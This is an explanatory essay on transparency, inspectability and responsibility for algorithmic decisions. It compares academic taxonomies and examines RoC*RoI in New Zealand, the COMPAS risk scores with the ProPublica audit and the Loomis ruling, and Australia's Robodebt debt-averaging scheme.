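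In *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability of artificial intelligence*, Hauer, Krafft and Zweig distinguish transparency from inspectability by what the recipient can do. In their terms, a transparency mechanism discloses information about how people developed a system or how they use it, while an inspectability mechanism lets an outsider query the system. For example, an investigator might enter the details of an invented applicant aged 23, change the age to 65, and see whether the score changes.

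In the New Zealand paper, "inspectability" covers a system's origin and workings, however someone learns about them. Hauer and colleagues use the word differently, to mean access that lets an outsider explore and experiment. By their definition, an outside audit qualifies even if the auditor never sees the code, but a published description of the algorithm counts only as transparency.

Hauer and colleagues list 15 transparency mechanisms across eight phases of a system's life, from the first statement of requirements to its evaluation in use. They list only three inspectability mechanisms: access to the data, to the system's outputs for any chosen input, and to its outputs in actual operation. They estimate that disclosing information generally has a low cost, giving access to the data a medium cost, and giving access to the outputs a high cost. An operator who gave such access would have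 to protect personal data and would risk exposing trade secrets.

They regard source code as neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding how a learned system behaves. The model depends on the code, the data, various settings and, with some methods, the order in which the developers feed in the cases. An outsider can usually study the model by experiment without reading any code.

Hauer and colleagues attach an "actor" to every mechanism in their scheme rather than giving responsibility a separate branch. The actor is the person or body that has to explain and justify that piece of the work. For example, the people who organised the labelling of the training data answer for the labels, and the operator answers for the judgment that the system is good enough for its intended use. This conveniently keeps the two aims together, although having to explain a choice is not the same as being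 liable for its consequences.

Williams, Cloete and colleagues, in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, describe British guidance that includes both aims. The guidance, from the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator) and the Alan Turing Institute, distinguishes six kinds of explanation. A "rationale explanation" gives the reasons for a decision. A "responsibility explanation" identifies who developed and manages the system and whom to contact for a human review. The other four cover data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. The person to contact may be neither to blame nor liable.

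Williams and colleagues place accountability at the end of a sequence, whereas the New Zealand tree starts from it. In their account, an operator makes information available and understandable and then uses it to explain the system, outsiders review what they need to, and finally someone is held accountable. The purpose of holding someone accountable determines what information is necessary. For example, a tribunal compensating one applicant needs different facts from a regulator trying to prevent future errors.

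They also separate information that operators should volunteer from information that others must seek. An operator who chooses what to explain may leave things out, which is a reason to give outsiders a way to ask their own questions.

Transparency can be defined by its purpose alone. On this view, something is transparent to an audience for a given purpose when that audience can obtain the relevant information and understand it well enough to serve the purpose. Moral transparency is transparency for the purpose of judging whether a system supports or conflicts with values such as fairness and privacy. It does not depend on anyone's willingness to be open. If a whistleblower leaked the benefit agency's error rates, the software would become more transparent against the agency's wishes. ISO's international standard *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) also accounts for the audience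 by describing how each kind of information bears on the objectives of different stakeholders.

### Five items in five schemes

Suppose an investigator asks the benefit agency for the software's source code, the purchase contract, the error rates for different groups of applicants, the name of the official in charge of the software, and the incident record, which is a log of known failures and what staff did about each. The table shows where each item belongs. A dagger marks a placement inferred from the definitions because the authors do not discuss the item or anything that plainly includes it. "None" means that no category seems to fit, which is also an inference.

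| Item | Gavaghan and colleagues | Walmsley | Andrada and colleagues | Loi and Spielkamp | Hauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Inspectability, technical | Functional | Reflective, information | Internal control, or public transparency if published† | Transparency† |
| Purchase contract | Inspectability, process | Outward, values† | Reflective, information† | Internal control, or public transparency if published† | Transparency† |
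| Error rates by group | None | Outward, description† | Reflective, information† | Internal control, or public transparency if published | Transparency if published, inspectability if outsiders can test |
| Name of the official in charge | Responsibility† | None | None | Identifying who is responsible | Transparency† |
| Incident record | Responsibility† | Outward, description† | Reflective, information† | Internal control, or public transparency if published | Transparency† |

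All the taxonomies cover the source code, although it may be the least useful of the five items to the applicant. The New Zealand taxonomy covers the official but not the error rates. Walmsley's scheme and that of Andrada and colleagues cover the error rates but not the official, so an agency could meet every requirement in either scheme without naming anyone accountable.

The contract is hard to classify. It may reveal the commercial motives that Walmsley counts among a system's values, but a lawyer would read it mainly to see whether the supplier or the agency agreed to pay for errors. None of the five schemes puts it under responsibility, where it would probably matter most to the applicant.

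The placements of the incident record are the least certain. Its entries describe past failures, so it fits the New Zealand idea of responsibility as correcting a past harm. A series of similar entries could also point to a fault in the software, and a complete record would be a rough measure of the software's effects. The record could also show what people at the agency knew. If staff noted in March that the software misread work histories and kept using it until June, the refusals in May are much harder to excuse.

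Moral transparency has no column because it has no fixed categories. For example, the official's name may be all an applicant needs to make a complaint, but it is little help to a researcher who wants to know whether the software treats people fairly.

### The argument that responsibility requires inspectability

Calls for transparency often rest on an assumed link with accountability, as Aula and Erkkilä observe. Some philosophers think that the link is real and very close. If they are right, responsibility and inspectability cannot be separate aims, because nobody can be responsible for what a system does unless somebody can inspect it. The argument runs as follows:

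1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they could have known about and controlled what caused it.
2. If nobody can inspect a system, nobody can know or control how it will decide a particular case.
3. Therefore, when such a system decides wrongly and causes harm, nobody is responsible.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the argument its best-known form in 2004. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is to blame for a defect and the operator for misuse. A machine that learns may keep changing after it leaves the manufacturer, and its operator, who did not write the rules it follows, may be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over some of the machine's actions to be fairly held responsible for them. He called this a responsibility gap and thought society would have to face it or stop using such machines.

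In 2020, Mark Coeckelbergh traced the control and knowledge conditions for responsibility back to Aristotle and added the point of view of the person affected. He argued that being responsible also means owing that person an answer. An official who doesn't know why the software refused the benefit applicant can't properly answer her, so Coeckelbergh treats explainability as part of what responsibility requires.

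The argument applies easily to the applicant's case. The clerk did not choose the software and could not see how it worked. Neither the agency nor the supplier's programmers could have predicted the applicant's score. All of them can truthfully say they did not know the software would give her a 74.

Its first premise is ambiguous, however. It may mean that people must understand the mechanism that causes a harm, or only that they must be able to foresee and prevent the harm. The premise is false in the stronger sense. A driver who ignores a warning light and crashes when the brakes fail is to blame, even if she has no idea how brakes work. The weaker sense is more plausible, but then the second premise doesn't always hold, because people can often foresee that a system will make errors, and stop using it, without looking inside.

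Loi and Spielkamp give a further reason to doubt that opacity is the root of the problem. They imagine a personnel officer in a public body who ranks job candidates with rating software. Her managers have pressed her to use it and given her little training or time. When a rejected candidate asks for her reasons, she says truthfully that the software seemed the best way to rank candidates fairly. But the software was unsuitable for that post, and nobody had told her.

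Her answer is honest but inadequate, and blaming her would not make it adequate. The managers bear much of the responsibility, yet the candidate has no right to question them. The same thing could happen with a program simple enough to print on one page. In such a case, a right to question the managers would help the candidate more than a right to inspect the model.

### Liability without knowledge, and the choice to deploy

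The law can avoid the argument, because legal responsibility does not always depend on knowledge or control. Under strict liability, a party must pay for certain harms even if it took all reasonable care. In many countries the keeper of a tiger must compensate anyone it mauls, even if the cage was well built, and product liability law applies a similar principle to defective goods. If the benefit agency were strictly liable for wrongful refusals, the applicant would only have to prove that she qualified and that the agency refused her.

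Inspection can still be needed under strict liability. The injured person must still show that the party's activity or product caused the harm. This is simple with a refusal letter but may be difficult after a collision between two automated vehicles. The agency might also want to recover the money from its supplier, and that dispute could depend on what went wrong inside the software.

More importantly, this reply covers only legal responsibility. The keeper of the tiger must pay even if he did nothing wrong. Similarly, a law that makes a human reviewer responsible for whatever a system recommends can settle who is liable, but it cannot make an untrained clerk deserve blame for an error the clerk had no chance to notice.

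A reply based on the choice to deploy a system covers moral responsibility as well. Loi and Spielkamp point out that delegating a task to a machine is still a human act, although they think pressure and ignorance complicate responsibility for it. The agency could not have known that this applicant would score 74, but it knew that it was buying software it could not inspect, that it would use the software to refuse people money for their rent, and that it had set the limit at 70. If it did this without testing the software, it took a serious risk with other people's homes, and it can be to blame for that even though each error came as a surprise.

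Philosophers often treat drunk drivers in the same way. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when she crashes, but she was sober when she decided to drink and drive, so her responsibility goes back to that decision. The comparison fits an agency that ignores a known danger, but it fits less well if the agency took expert advice and tested its software thoroughly.

To assess the decision to deploy, an investigator needs to know what the agency knew at the time. That is more likely to be found in the purchase contract, the test results and the minutes of meetings than in the model's weights. So blame does depend on some transparency, but mostly on process transparency and evidence of effects. An agency can have both for a neural network that no one fully understands.

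Knowledge of effects also builds up while a system is in use. There may be nobody to blame the first time a model fails in an unexpected way, but by the tenth similar failure the operator has had the chance to notice. An operator that keeps no incident record cannot easily claim ignorance, since it chose not to look. The same applies to legal responsibility wherever that depends on whether someone was careless.

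The reply applies to those who decided to use the software and had a real choice, and much less to the clerk they instructed to use it. If many officials each approved a small part of the purchase, it may be hard to say whose decision it was. If a supplier hid poor test results from an agency that reasonably relied on it, much of the agency's blame would shift to the supplier.

It also leaves a gap when everyone acted well. Suppose the supplier tested its model honestly, and the agency ran a careful trial, monitored the results and offered a quick appeal, but the software wrongly refused one applicant for a reason nobody could have foreseen. Strict liability would ensure she received her money, but perhaps nobody would deserve blame, as after an ordinary accident.

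Coeckelbergh's point that people are owed an answer would still apply to her. The agency could tell her why it had chosen the software, how often the software was wrong and what she could do about the refusal, and it could apologise and compensate her. If she asked why the software had turned her down in particular, the agency would have to say that it did not know.

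## Reoffending scores in New Zealand and the United States

The benefit agency's score is a made-up example, but criminal justice systems have used similar scores for decades to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. New Zealand's Department of Corrections uses one called RoC*RoI, and many American courts and prison services have used one called COMPAS. The department has disclosed what goes into RoC*RoI, while the company that sells COMPAS has kept its formula secret. Even so, COMPAS is the score whose errors journalists measured in detail and broke down by race.

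### What each score predicts, and from what

RoC*RoI is short for "risk of reconviction times risk of re-imprisonment". Each score is the probability that a court will convict a person again and send them to prison within five years of their release, or of the start of a community sentence. Someone with an 80% chance of a new conviction, and a 50% chance of prison if convicted, would score 0.4. Johnston, the department's head of research, explains in *Assessing risk of re-offending* (2021) that scores below 0.3 count as low risk and scores of 0.7 or more as high.

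The department developed the formula with the University of Canterbury in 1995 and has used it generally since 2001. It has about 35 variables, mostly drawn from court records. A public list of the 22 variables in the reconviction half includes the time a person has spent out of prison since age 13, the seriousness of past offences, and whether the main current offence is a driving offence. Most of the variables have separate male and female versions, so any reader can see that the formula treats the sexes differently. The list does not give the weight of each variable in the formula.

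COMPAS dates from 1998 and is made by Northpointe, now called Equivant. It rates people from 1 to 10 on several risks, including the risk of any new offence within two years and the risk of a violent one. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the American news organisation ProPublica, reports that the scores are based on 137 questions, which defendants answer themselves or staff fill in from criminal records. Northpointe told ProPublica that the formula includes education and employment, but would not share the calculations.

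The company has named the statistical methods it uses. One of them, logistic regression, is also the basis of RoC*RoI, so COMPAS may be no harder to understand. Under the New Zealand taxonomy, the obstacle with COMPAS is accessibility.

RoC*RoI predicts convictions and prison sentences, and researchers usually test COMPAS against new arrests. Neither score predicts offending itself, because nobody has a complete record of who commits crimes. In StatsChat's *Algorithmic bias in justice* (2019), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley warns of a "potentially very nasty feedback loop". If police watch one group more closely, its members get longer records, which raise their scores and can bring them even more attention.

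Different people are responsible for how each score is used. New Zealand's corrections department built RoC*RoI, runs it, and uses it to decide who gets a place on a rehabilitation programme. The Parole Board considers the score when deciding whether to release a prisoner early, but makes the decision itself. According to a 2009 department document, reports to sentencing judges had included the score, but Johnston wrote in 2021 that judges do not receive it. With COMPAS, a private company supplies the formula, a sheriff's office or prison service produces the scores, and a judge decides what to do with them.

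### An audit without the formula

ProPublica's reporters tested COMPAS by comparing its scores with what people went on to do. They chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. Judges in the county used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. The sheriff's office gave the reporters the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014.

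According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the team kept the 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, and matched them to scores by name and date of birth. The team checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75% of them. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out minor matters such as traffic tickets, and treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. To compare errors, it used the 7,214 people whom it considered to have two years of records.

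Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. These percentages are the false-positive rates. The opposite error was more common for white defendants, with 48% of white reoffenders having received a low score, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders. When the team counted only scores of 8 or more as predictions of reoffending, the false-positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a wider gap in relative terms.

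The audit mistakenly included some reoffenders whom the county had scored less than two years before the records ended, while leaving out people scored equally late who had not reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false-positive and false-negative rates hardly changed, because the first is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the second only from people who did. The audit's finding about race therefore still holds after the correction.

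Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias in a report. It argued that ProPublica had ignored the different rates at which Black and white defendants reoffended, and that the predictions were "equally accurate for blacks and whites". On this view, a score is fair if it corresponds to the same likelihood of reoffending in every group, which statisticians call calibration. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues reported in the *Washington Post* in 2016 that the same data supported Northpointe's claim. Of the defendants who scored 7, 60% of the white ones and 61% of the Black ones reoffended. ProPublica answered Northpointe point by point and stood by its conclusions.

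### Why both sides could be right

Both sets of figures can be correct because they divide the same mistakes by different totals. Northpointe calculated what share of the people with a given score reoffended, while ProPublica calculated what share of the people who had not reoffended had received a high score. When one group reoffends more often than another, the two calculations usually lead to different conclusions.

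Suppose a tool sorts two groups of 1,000 people each into high and low risk. In both groups, 60% of the people rated high reoffend, as do 20% of those rated low. The groups differ only in their overall reoffending rate, which is 44% in group A and 32% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high, reoffend | 360 | 180 |
| Rated high, do not reoffend | 240 | 120 |
| Rated low, reoffend | 80 | 140 |
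| Rated low, do not reoffend | 320 | 560 |
| Share of those rated high who reoffend | 360 of 600 = 60% | 180 of 300 = 60% |
| False-positive rate | 240 of 560 = 43% | 120 of 680 = 18% |
| False-negative rate | 80 of 440 = 18% | 140 of 320 = 44% |

A judge who looks only at the rating can treat the two groups alike, because "high" means a 60% risk of reoffending in both. But among people who will never offend again, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to be rated high. The tool rates more of group A high because more of them reoffend, and some of the people it rates high will not.

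The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of those rated high who reoffend, and *m* the false-negative rate. Then:

false-positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*)

The tool correctly flags a fraction *p*(1 − *m*) of the group. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − *v*) / *v* others wrongly. Dividing the wrongly flagged fraction of the group by the fraction who do not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the false-positive rate. If two groups have the same *v* and the same *m* but different values of *p*, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or catches no reoffenders. In the audit's figures, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

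A county could equalise the false-positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but it would then treat people with the same estimated risk differently by race. Which inequality is worse is a moral and legal question that reading the formula would not answer. The calculation also uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes. If Black residents are more likely than white residents to be arrested for the same conduct, part of the difference in *p* comes from policing, and a score that is equally calibrated for arrests may not be equally calibrated for crimes.

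### What Eric Loomis could see

Eric Loomis wanted to examine the COMPAS formula itself. Wisconsin prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His COMPAS scores were high on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. He was sentenced to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

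On appeal, Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the scores without knowing how COMPAS weighed the facts about him. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could see the scores and a list of 21 questions with the answers recorded for him, including that police had arrested him 12 times before. He could correct any wrong answer and argue that other facts made the scores misleading. The court did not order Northpointe to disclose the weights.

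Under that arrangement, a defendant could find a clerical error but not a bad formula. Loomis could confirm the 12 arrests but not learn how much they had raised his score. His expert witness pointed out that the sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS had compared him with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The supreme court noted that the tool had compared him with a national sample, and that Wisconsin had not yet finished testing it on the state's own population.

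Loomis also objected to the use of his sex. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how it used sex. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state maintained that it only compared men with other men. The court did not decide which was true. It held that taking sex into account made predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. In New Zealand, the public list of variables would have settled at least the factual part of this dispute.

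The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but restricted how they use them. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report containing the scores must carry written warnings, including that the company keeps the weights secret and that some studies have raised questions about racial disparity.

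These rules leave the judge responsible for the sentence. Northpointe was not a party to the case, and the ruling did not require it to explain or defend individual scores. But a judge may find it hard to carry out that responsibility properly, because COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, which judges already consider. A judge who adds a high score to a long record may be counting the same arrests twice, and a warning that the weights are secret does not show how much of the score is repetition.

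The judges of the supreme court also had trouble finding out how COMPAS worked. They repeatedly asked both sides and received few answers. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it without explanation, over her dissent.

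The sentencing judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the supreme court accepted this. The judge's statement is weak evidence if people know their own motives as poorly as described in the New Zealand taxonomy. The law-journal article *Algorithmic Injustice* argues that the court's decision failed to protect defendants' right to a fair process. Equivant presented the decision as a success in its notice *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, which stated that the state could continue to use COMPAS to help judges with sentencing.

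Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to take the case (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*), but the Court declined in June 2017. This left the Wisconsin ruling in place without a national rule on secret formulas. Some states have since written their own requirements. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) reproduces one set of rules that describes the statistical tests behind a state's tool, lists the factors that proved predictive and prints the scale. Oregon requires more than one tool for assessing people due for release on probation. A second tool can limit the influence of bias in the first, but only if its developers worked independently, because two tools trained on the same arrest records could easily share the same fault.

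### The Māori challenge to RoC*RoI

RoC*RoI originally included ethnicity. According to the NZ Herald, it automatically gave a Māori offender a higher score than a non-Māori offender with a similar background and crime. Tom Hemopo, a probation officer, objected when the department introduced the system. His superiors warned him he could face disciplinary action if he refused to attend training in it.

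In 2002 Hemopo took a claim on behalf of Ngāti Kahungunu, a Māori tribe, to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates complaints that the government has breached the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown. According to the Tribunal's summary, published in Scoop's *Offender Assessment Policies Report* (2005), he complained that the formula used ethnicity, gave Māori ethnicity more weight than any other, and so influenced how the system sentenced and managed Māori offenders. He could not have made this argument without knowing the formula's inputs. As a member of staff he was well placed to learn them, although the department had published an account of its statistical models in 1999.

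The department reviewed the tool before the hearing in December 2004 and changed the ethnicity variable so that it no longer affected the score. Hemopo then put less emphasis on this part of his claim. The Tribunal found no evidence that RoC*RoI had harmed any Māori person or group. Johnston quotes the Tribunal as also finding that the failure to consult Māori adequately while developing the tool was "plainly inconsistent with Treaty principles". In the Tribunal's summary, the criticism of poor consultation is about a second tool, which assessed the cultural needs of Māori offenders.

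The inspection thus led to the removal of an objectionable input, but it did not establish that the input had hurt anyone or settle whether the remaining inputs were fair. The New Zealand Department of Corrections tried to draw a conclusion about this in *Over-representation of Māori in the criminal justice system* (2007), in the chapter *2.5 Findings from Reconviction/Re-imprisonment Analysis*. Setting ethnicity to zero had at first reduced the formula's accuracy by 2%, but after an update with newer records, the department could remove ethnicity with no measurable loss of accuracy. The department inferred that when an offender is convicted again, ethnicity does not significantly affect whether a judge chooses prison.

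The inference is weaker than it looks, because criminal records can act as a proxy for ethnicity if police and courts have treated Māori more harshly in the past. Johnston notes that New Zealand's police have acknowledged bias in their front-line work. The economist Alexander Plum (2025) also reports evidence of unequal sentencing. His article *Māori face harsher sentences than NZ Europeans for similar drink-driving offences* describes a study of people facing their first drink-driving charge, so a long record of such offences cannot explain the difference.

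The arithmetic of the COMPAS dispute probably applies in New Zealand too. The New Zealand Department of Corrections' *Reducing Inequalities* reports that in the mid-2000s, 41.6% of Māori returned to prison within two years of release, compared with 34.6% of Europeans. Among people who would not return, a score that is equally well calibrated for both groups is therefore likely to mark a larger share of Māori than of Europeans as high risk. Johnston writes that RoC*RoI performs "very well" for Māori, but gives no false-positive rates by ethnicity. An auditor could not calculate them from the public list of variables, and would need the scores and later convictions of thousands of people, as ProPublica had for Broward County.

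Even those records might be incomplete. RNZ's *Kaupapa Māori study exposes gaps in prison data and support for Māori* reports that official prison figures undercount Māori, which would make any comparison of error rates less certain.

Hemopo later brought a second claim, this time about results. According to Vine's *Waitangi Tribunal*, he argued that the government had made no long-term commitment to reducing Māori reoffending. In 2017 the Waitangi Tribunal agreed that the government had breached its treaty obligations by failing to make this a priority. The Tribunal relied on an undisputed gap in reoffending rates, so it did not need to examine a formula. It also identified who had to act, which was only partly clear from the case about RoC*RoI's inputs. The Tribunal has since begun an inquiry into the whole justice system, described in New Zealand Police's *Te Rau o Tika*.

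### What inspection added to the measurements

A later fault in RoC*RoI shows how access to a formula can help once someone has measured its effects. The original developers fitted it to people convicted in 1983, 1988 and 1993. It stayed accurate for released prisoners, but by the 2010s it was overestimating the risk for people on community sentences. For every 100 of them with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, it predicted that about 45 would be reconvicted and imprisoned within five years, but only about half that number were.

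The department found the error by comparing predictions with outcomes, which an outsider with the same records could have done. To explain the error, it had to know the formula's variables. Police had begun to pursue drunk drivers more aggressively, and courts had gained new community sentences in 2007, so an old driving conviction no longer predicted prison in the same way. To correct the formula, the department's statisticians also needed its weights. They refitted the weights to the histories of about 40,000 people from 2011, which reduced the influence of driving and drug offences. Academics at Canterbury and a private analyst checked the work, and one reviewer independently reproduced the results.

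Johnston, whose team ran the tool, thinks the inflated scores were unlikely to have caused injustice, since at worst someone might have had to attend an unnecessary rehabilitation programme. People who had to attend one might disagree. Staff can override a score if they have evidence of a higher or lower risk. In a public request under the Official Information Act, Susan Jackman asked for the rules on overrides and obtained only part of what she wanted (*Roc*roi override*). In 2018 Daniel Wilson used the same law to ask whether the published offence-seriousness scores, one of the formula's inputs, were still accurate (*updated information regarding roc roi algorithm and seriousness of offence scores*). COMPAS defendants have no comparable way to ask Northpointe for its weights.

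The New Zealand Department of Corrections has now signed the Algorithm Charter. Its *Long Term Insights Briefing 2026* (2026) reports that it was responsible for 11,133 people in prison and 25,636 in the community at the end of January. In 2021 Johnston described RoC*RoI as central to how the department assesses risk, though less influential than before because staff also use newer tools.

Access to the COMPAS formula would have added little to the evidence that the tool's errors differ by race, and could not have made the two definitions of fairness compatible. It might have shown which of the 137 questions widened the racial gap and whether the tool needed them. Abrahamson cites a 2014 study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. A county could use such a result to choose a simpler tool without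 seeing Northpointe's code, but only the company could remove a harmful question from COMPAS.

Inspection matters more to the person who receives a score. Loomis could not learn from Broward County's error rates whether his own scores were too high, or from the list of his answers what they had contributed to those scores. Prisoners in New Zealand, by contrast, can learn what kinds of facts count towards their scores, but not how often the tool wrongly marks people like them as high risk. The department already holds the scores and reconviction records needed to calculate these error rates, and could publish the rates by ethnicity without releasing anyone's file.

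## Australia's Robodebt scheme: simple arithmetic and disputed responsibility

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a formula far simpler than RoC*RoI or COMPAS to claim money from people who had received social security benefits. A computer took a person's yearly earnings from tax records, divided them evenly across the year's fortnights, and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported at the time. If the figures differed and the person could not explain why, the government demanded repayment. The scheme, officially called Online Compliance Intervention, is known in Australia as Robodebt.

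Robodebt was rule-based automation, not machine learning, and understanding its rule requires no mathematics harder than dividing by 26. This makes it a good test of whether responsibility depends on inspectability, because an unreadable model could not have been the reason it was hard to find out who was at fault. Even so, official bodies were still deciding in 2026 which officials had done wrong.

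### Half a year's wages, spread over a whole year

Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, A$26,000 in total, and then his job ends. He claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that he is earning nothing. The scheme divides his yearly total by 26 and counts the result, A$1,000, as his income in every fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on the benefit |
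|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent under-reporting per fortnight | Not applicable | A$1,000 |

The size of his supposed debt depends on how earnings reduce the benefit. If the benefit were A$600 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, fortnightly earnings of A$1,000 would cut it by A$400. Over 13 fortnights he would appear to owe A$5,200, although he had received exactly what he was entitled to.

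Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Justice Murphy observed in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that many people on benefits don't, because their work is often casual or intermittent. The law required officials to assess the income a person had earned, derived or received in each fortnight, so anyone who compared the formula with the law could see that the formula calculated a different quantity.

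The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, explains that Australian agencies had used averaging for more than 30 years. Before Robodebt, experienced staff first asked employers and recipients for the details, and averaged only if they could not get them. Few cases seem to have gone wrong with this approach.

### Proof becomes the recipient's job

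The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had far more discrepancies than it could investigate. According to an internal email of November 2014, a single year's tax records had flagged 260,000 people, of whom staff could review about 30,000. The email proposed calculating debts automatically, without checking with employers. Mark Withnell, the manager responsible for payment integrity, expected savings of nearly A$1 billion over four years.

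The scheme saved labour largely by giving the work to recipients. The department asked them to explain the discrepancy and treated it as a debt if they didn't explain it. It could then take the money from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. Because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, some people needed payslips from casual jobs they had left five years earlier.

In its letters, the department pointed out a difference between its income figures and those of the tax office, and asked the recipient to confirm or update them. The man in the example could check his yearly total, find that A$26,000 was correct, and see nothing to dispute, because the mistake came from dividing that total afterwards.

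In July 2014, one of the department's lawyers had worried about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. Jason Ryman, one of the scheme's designers, replied that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". Another official recalled that the department and its lawyers had agreed that reviews and appeals would deal with the risk of inaccurate debts. However, many people paid without challenging the debts.

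The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The number who paid appears in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation.

### What the departments knew, and what they withheld

Officials at Human Services thought that the law allowed averaging. In a June 2014 minute, Ryman wrote that "the legislation itself is not a barrier", although policy permitted averaging only as a last resort. Late that year, lawyers at Social Services, the department responsible for policy, advised it that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income and might not allow averaging. Separate policy advice warned that the debts might be wrong.

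In February 2015, a briefing told Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, that the plan would need a change in the law. He signed the briefing and agreed that the departments should work on the change. By 3 March, officials had drafted a cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging. It stated that no new legislation was needed and that income would be assessed in the same way as before. A cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

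By the end of 2016, critics were publicly attacking the income averaging. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, warned about it in 2017. In the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that". So outsiders could work out the formula, but they could not see the history of legal doubts behind it.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had a better chance of discovering that history. A later public inquiry, the Royal Commission, found that senior officials at Social Services did not mention the 2014 legal advice when they met the Ombudsman's staff in January 2017. When the Ombudsman's office asked for the department's advice on averaging, the department sent the 2014 document and a new one. The Royal Commission considered the new advice incorrect and influenced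 by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. The department also claimed that the 2014 advice had concerned a different proposal, and withheld the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the claim was false.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The Ombudsman's office knew about the averaging and could in principle have compared it with the legislation. But the office would have found it much harder to conclude that the scheme was lawful if it had known that the department's own lawyers had doubted the same plan before it began.

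Individual recipients also won cases. Beach refers to many decisions in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected averaging as the basis for a debt, but the government kept using it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its important first-level rulings on social security, which would let other people use them.

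In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. In November the government stopped raising debts from averaging alone and conceded a Federal Court test case brought by Deanna Amato, whom Austaxpolicy describes as a victim of the scheme. The concession established that her debt was invalid, but it also meant no official had to explain in court who had approved the method or what they had known.

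### Repayment without proof of knowledge

According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), the government decided in 2020 to cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised for the scheme that June. The government also promised to refund what it had collected, and settled a class action for a further A$112 million without admitting liability.

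When Murphy approved that settlement in June 2021, he thought the recipients' best claim was for unjust enrichment, meaning the government had taken money it had no right to keep. To prove this, they needed little more than the formula, the law and a record of each payment. They did not have to prove that anyone had known the debts were unlawful.

Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" and thought that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually prefer a blunder to a conspiracy as an explanation.

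### An inquiry that could demand the files

In May 2022 the Australian Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs called for a Royal Commission in their report *Accountability and justice* (2022), which has a section on "the deliberate withholding of information". A new government took office that month and set up the commission in August under Catherine Holmes, a former judge.

A Royal Commission is a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain documents and make witnesses testify. It can't convict anyone or award compensation, but it can follow a decision from one department to another and question each person who handled it. A court, by contrast, usually hears only the dispute the parties bring to it, and they may settle before anyone gives evidence.

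The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 180 notices to produce documents and 200 to give information. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses testified. In her July 2023 report, Commissioner Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

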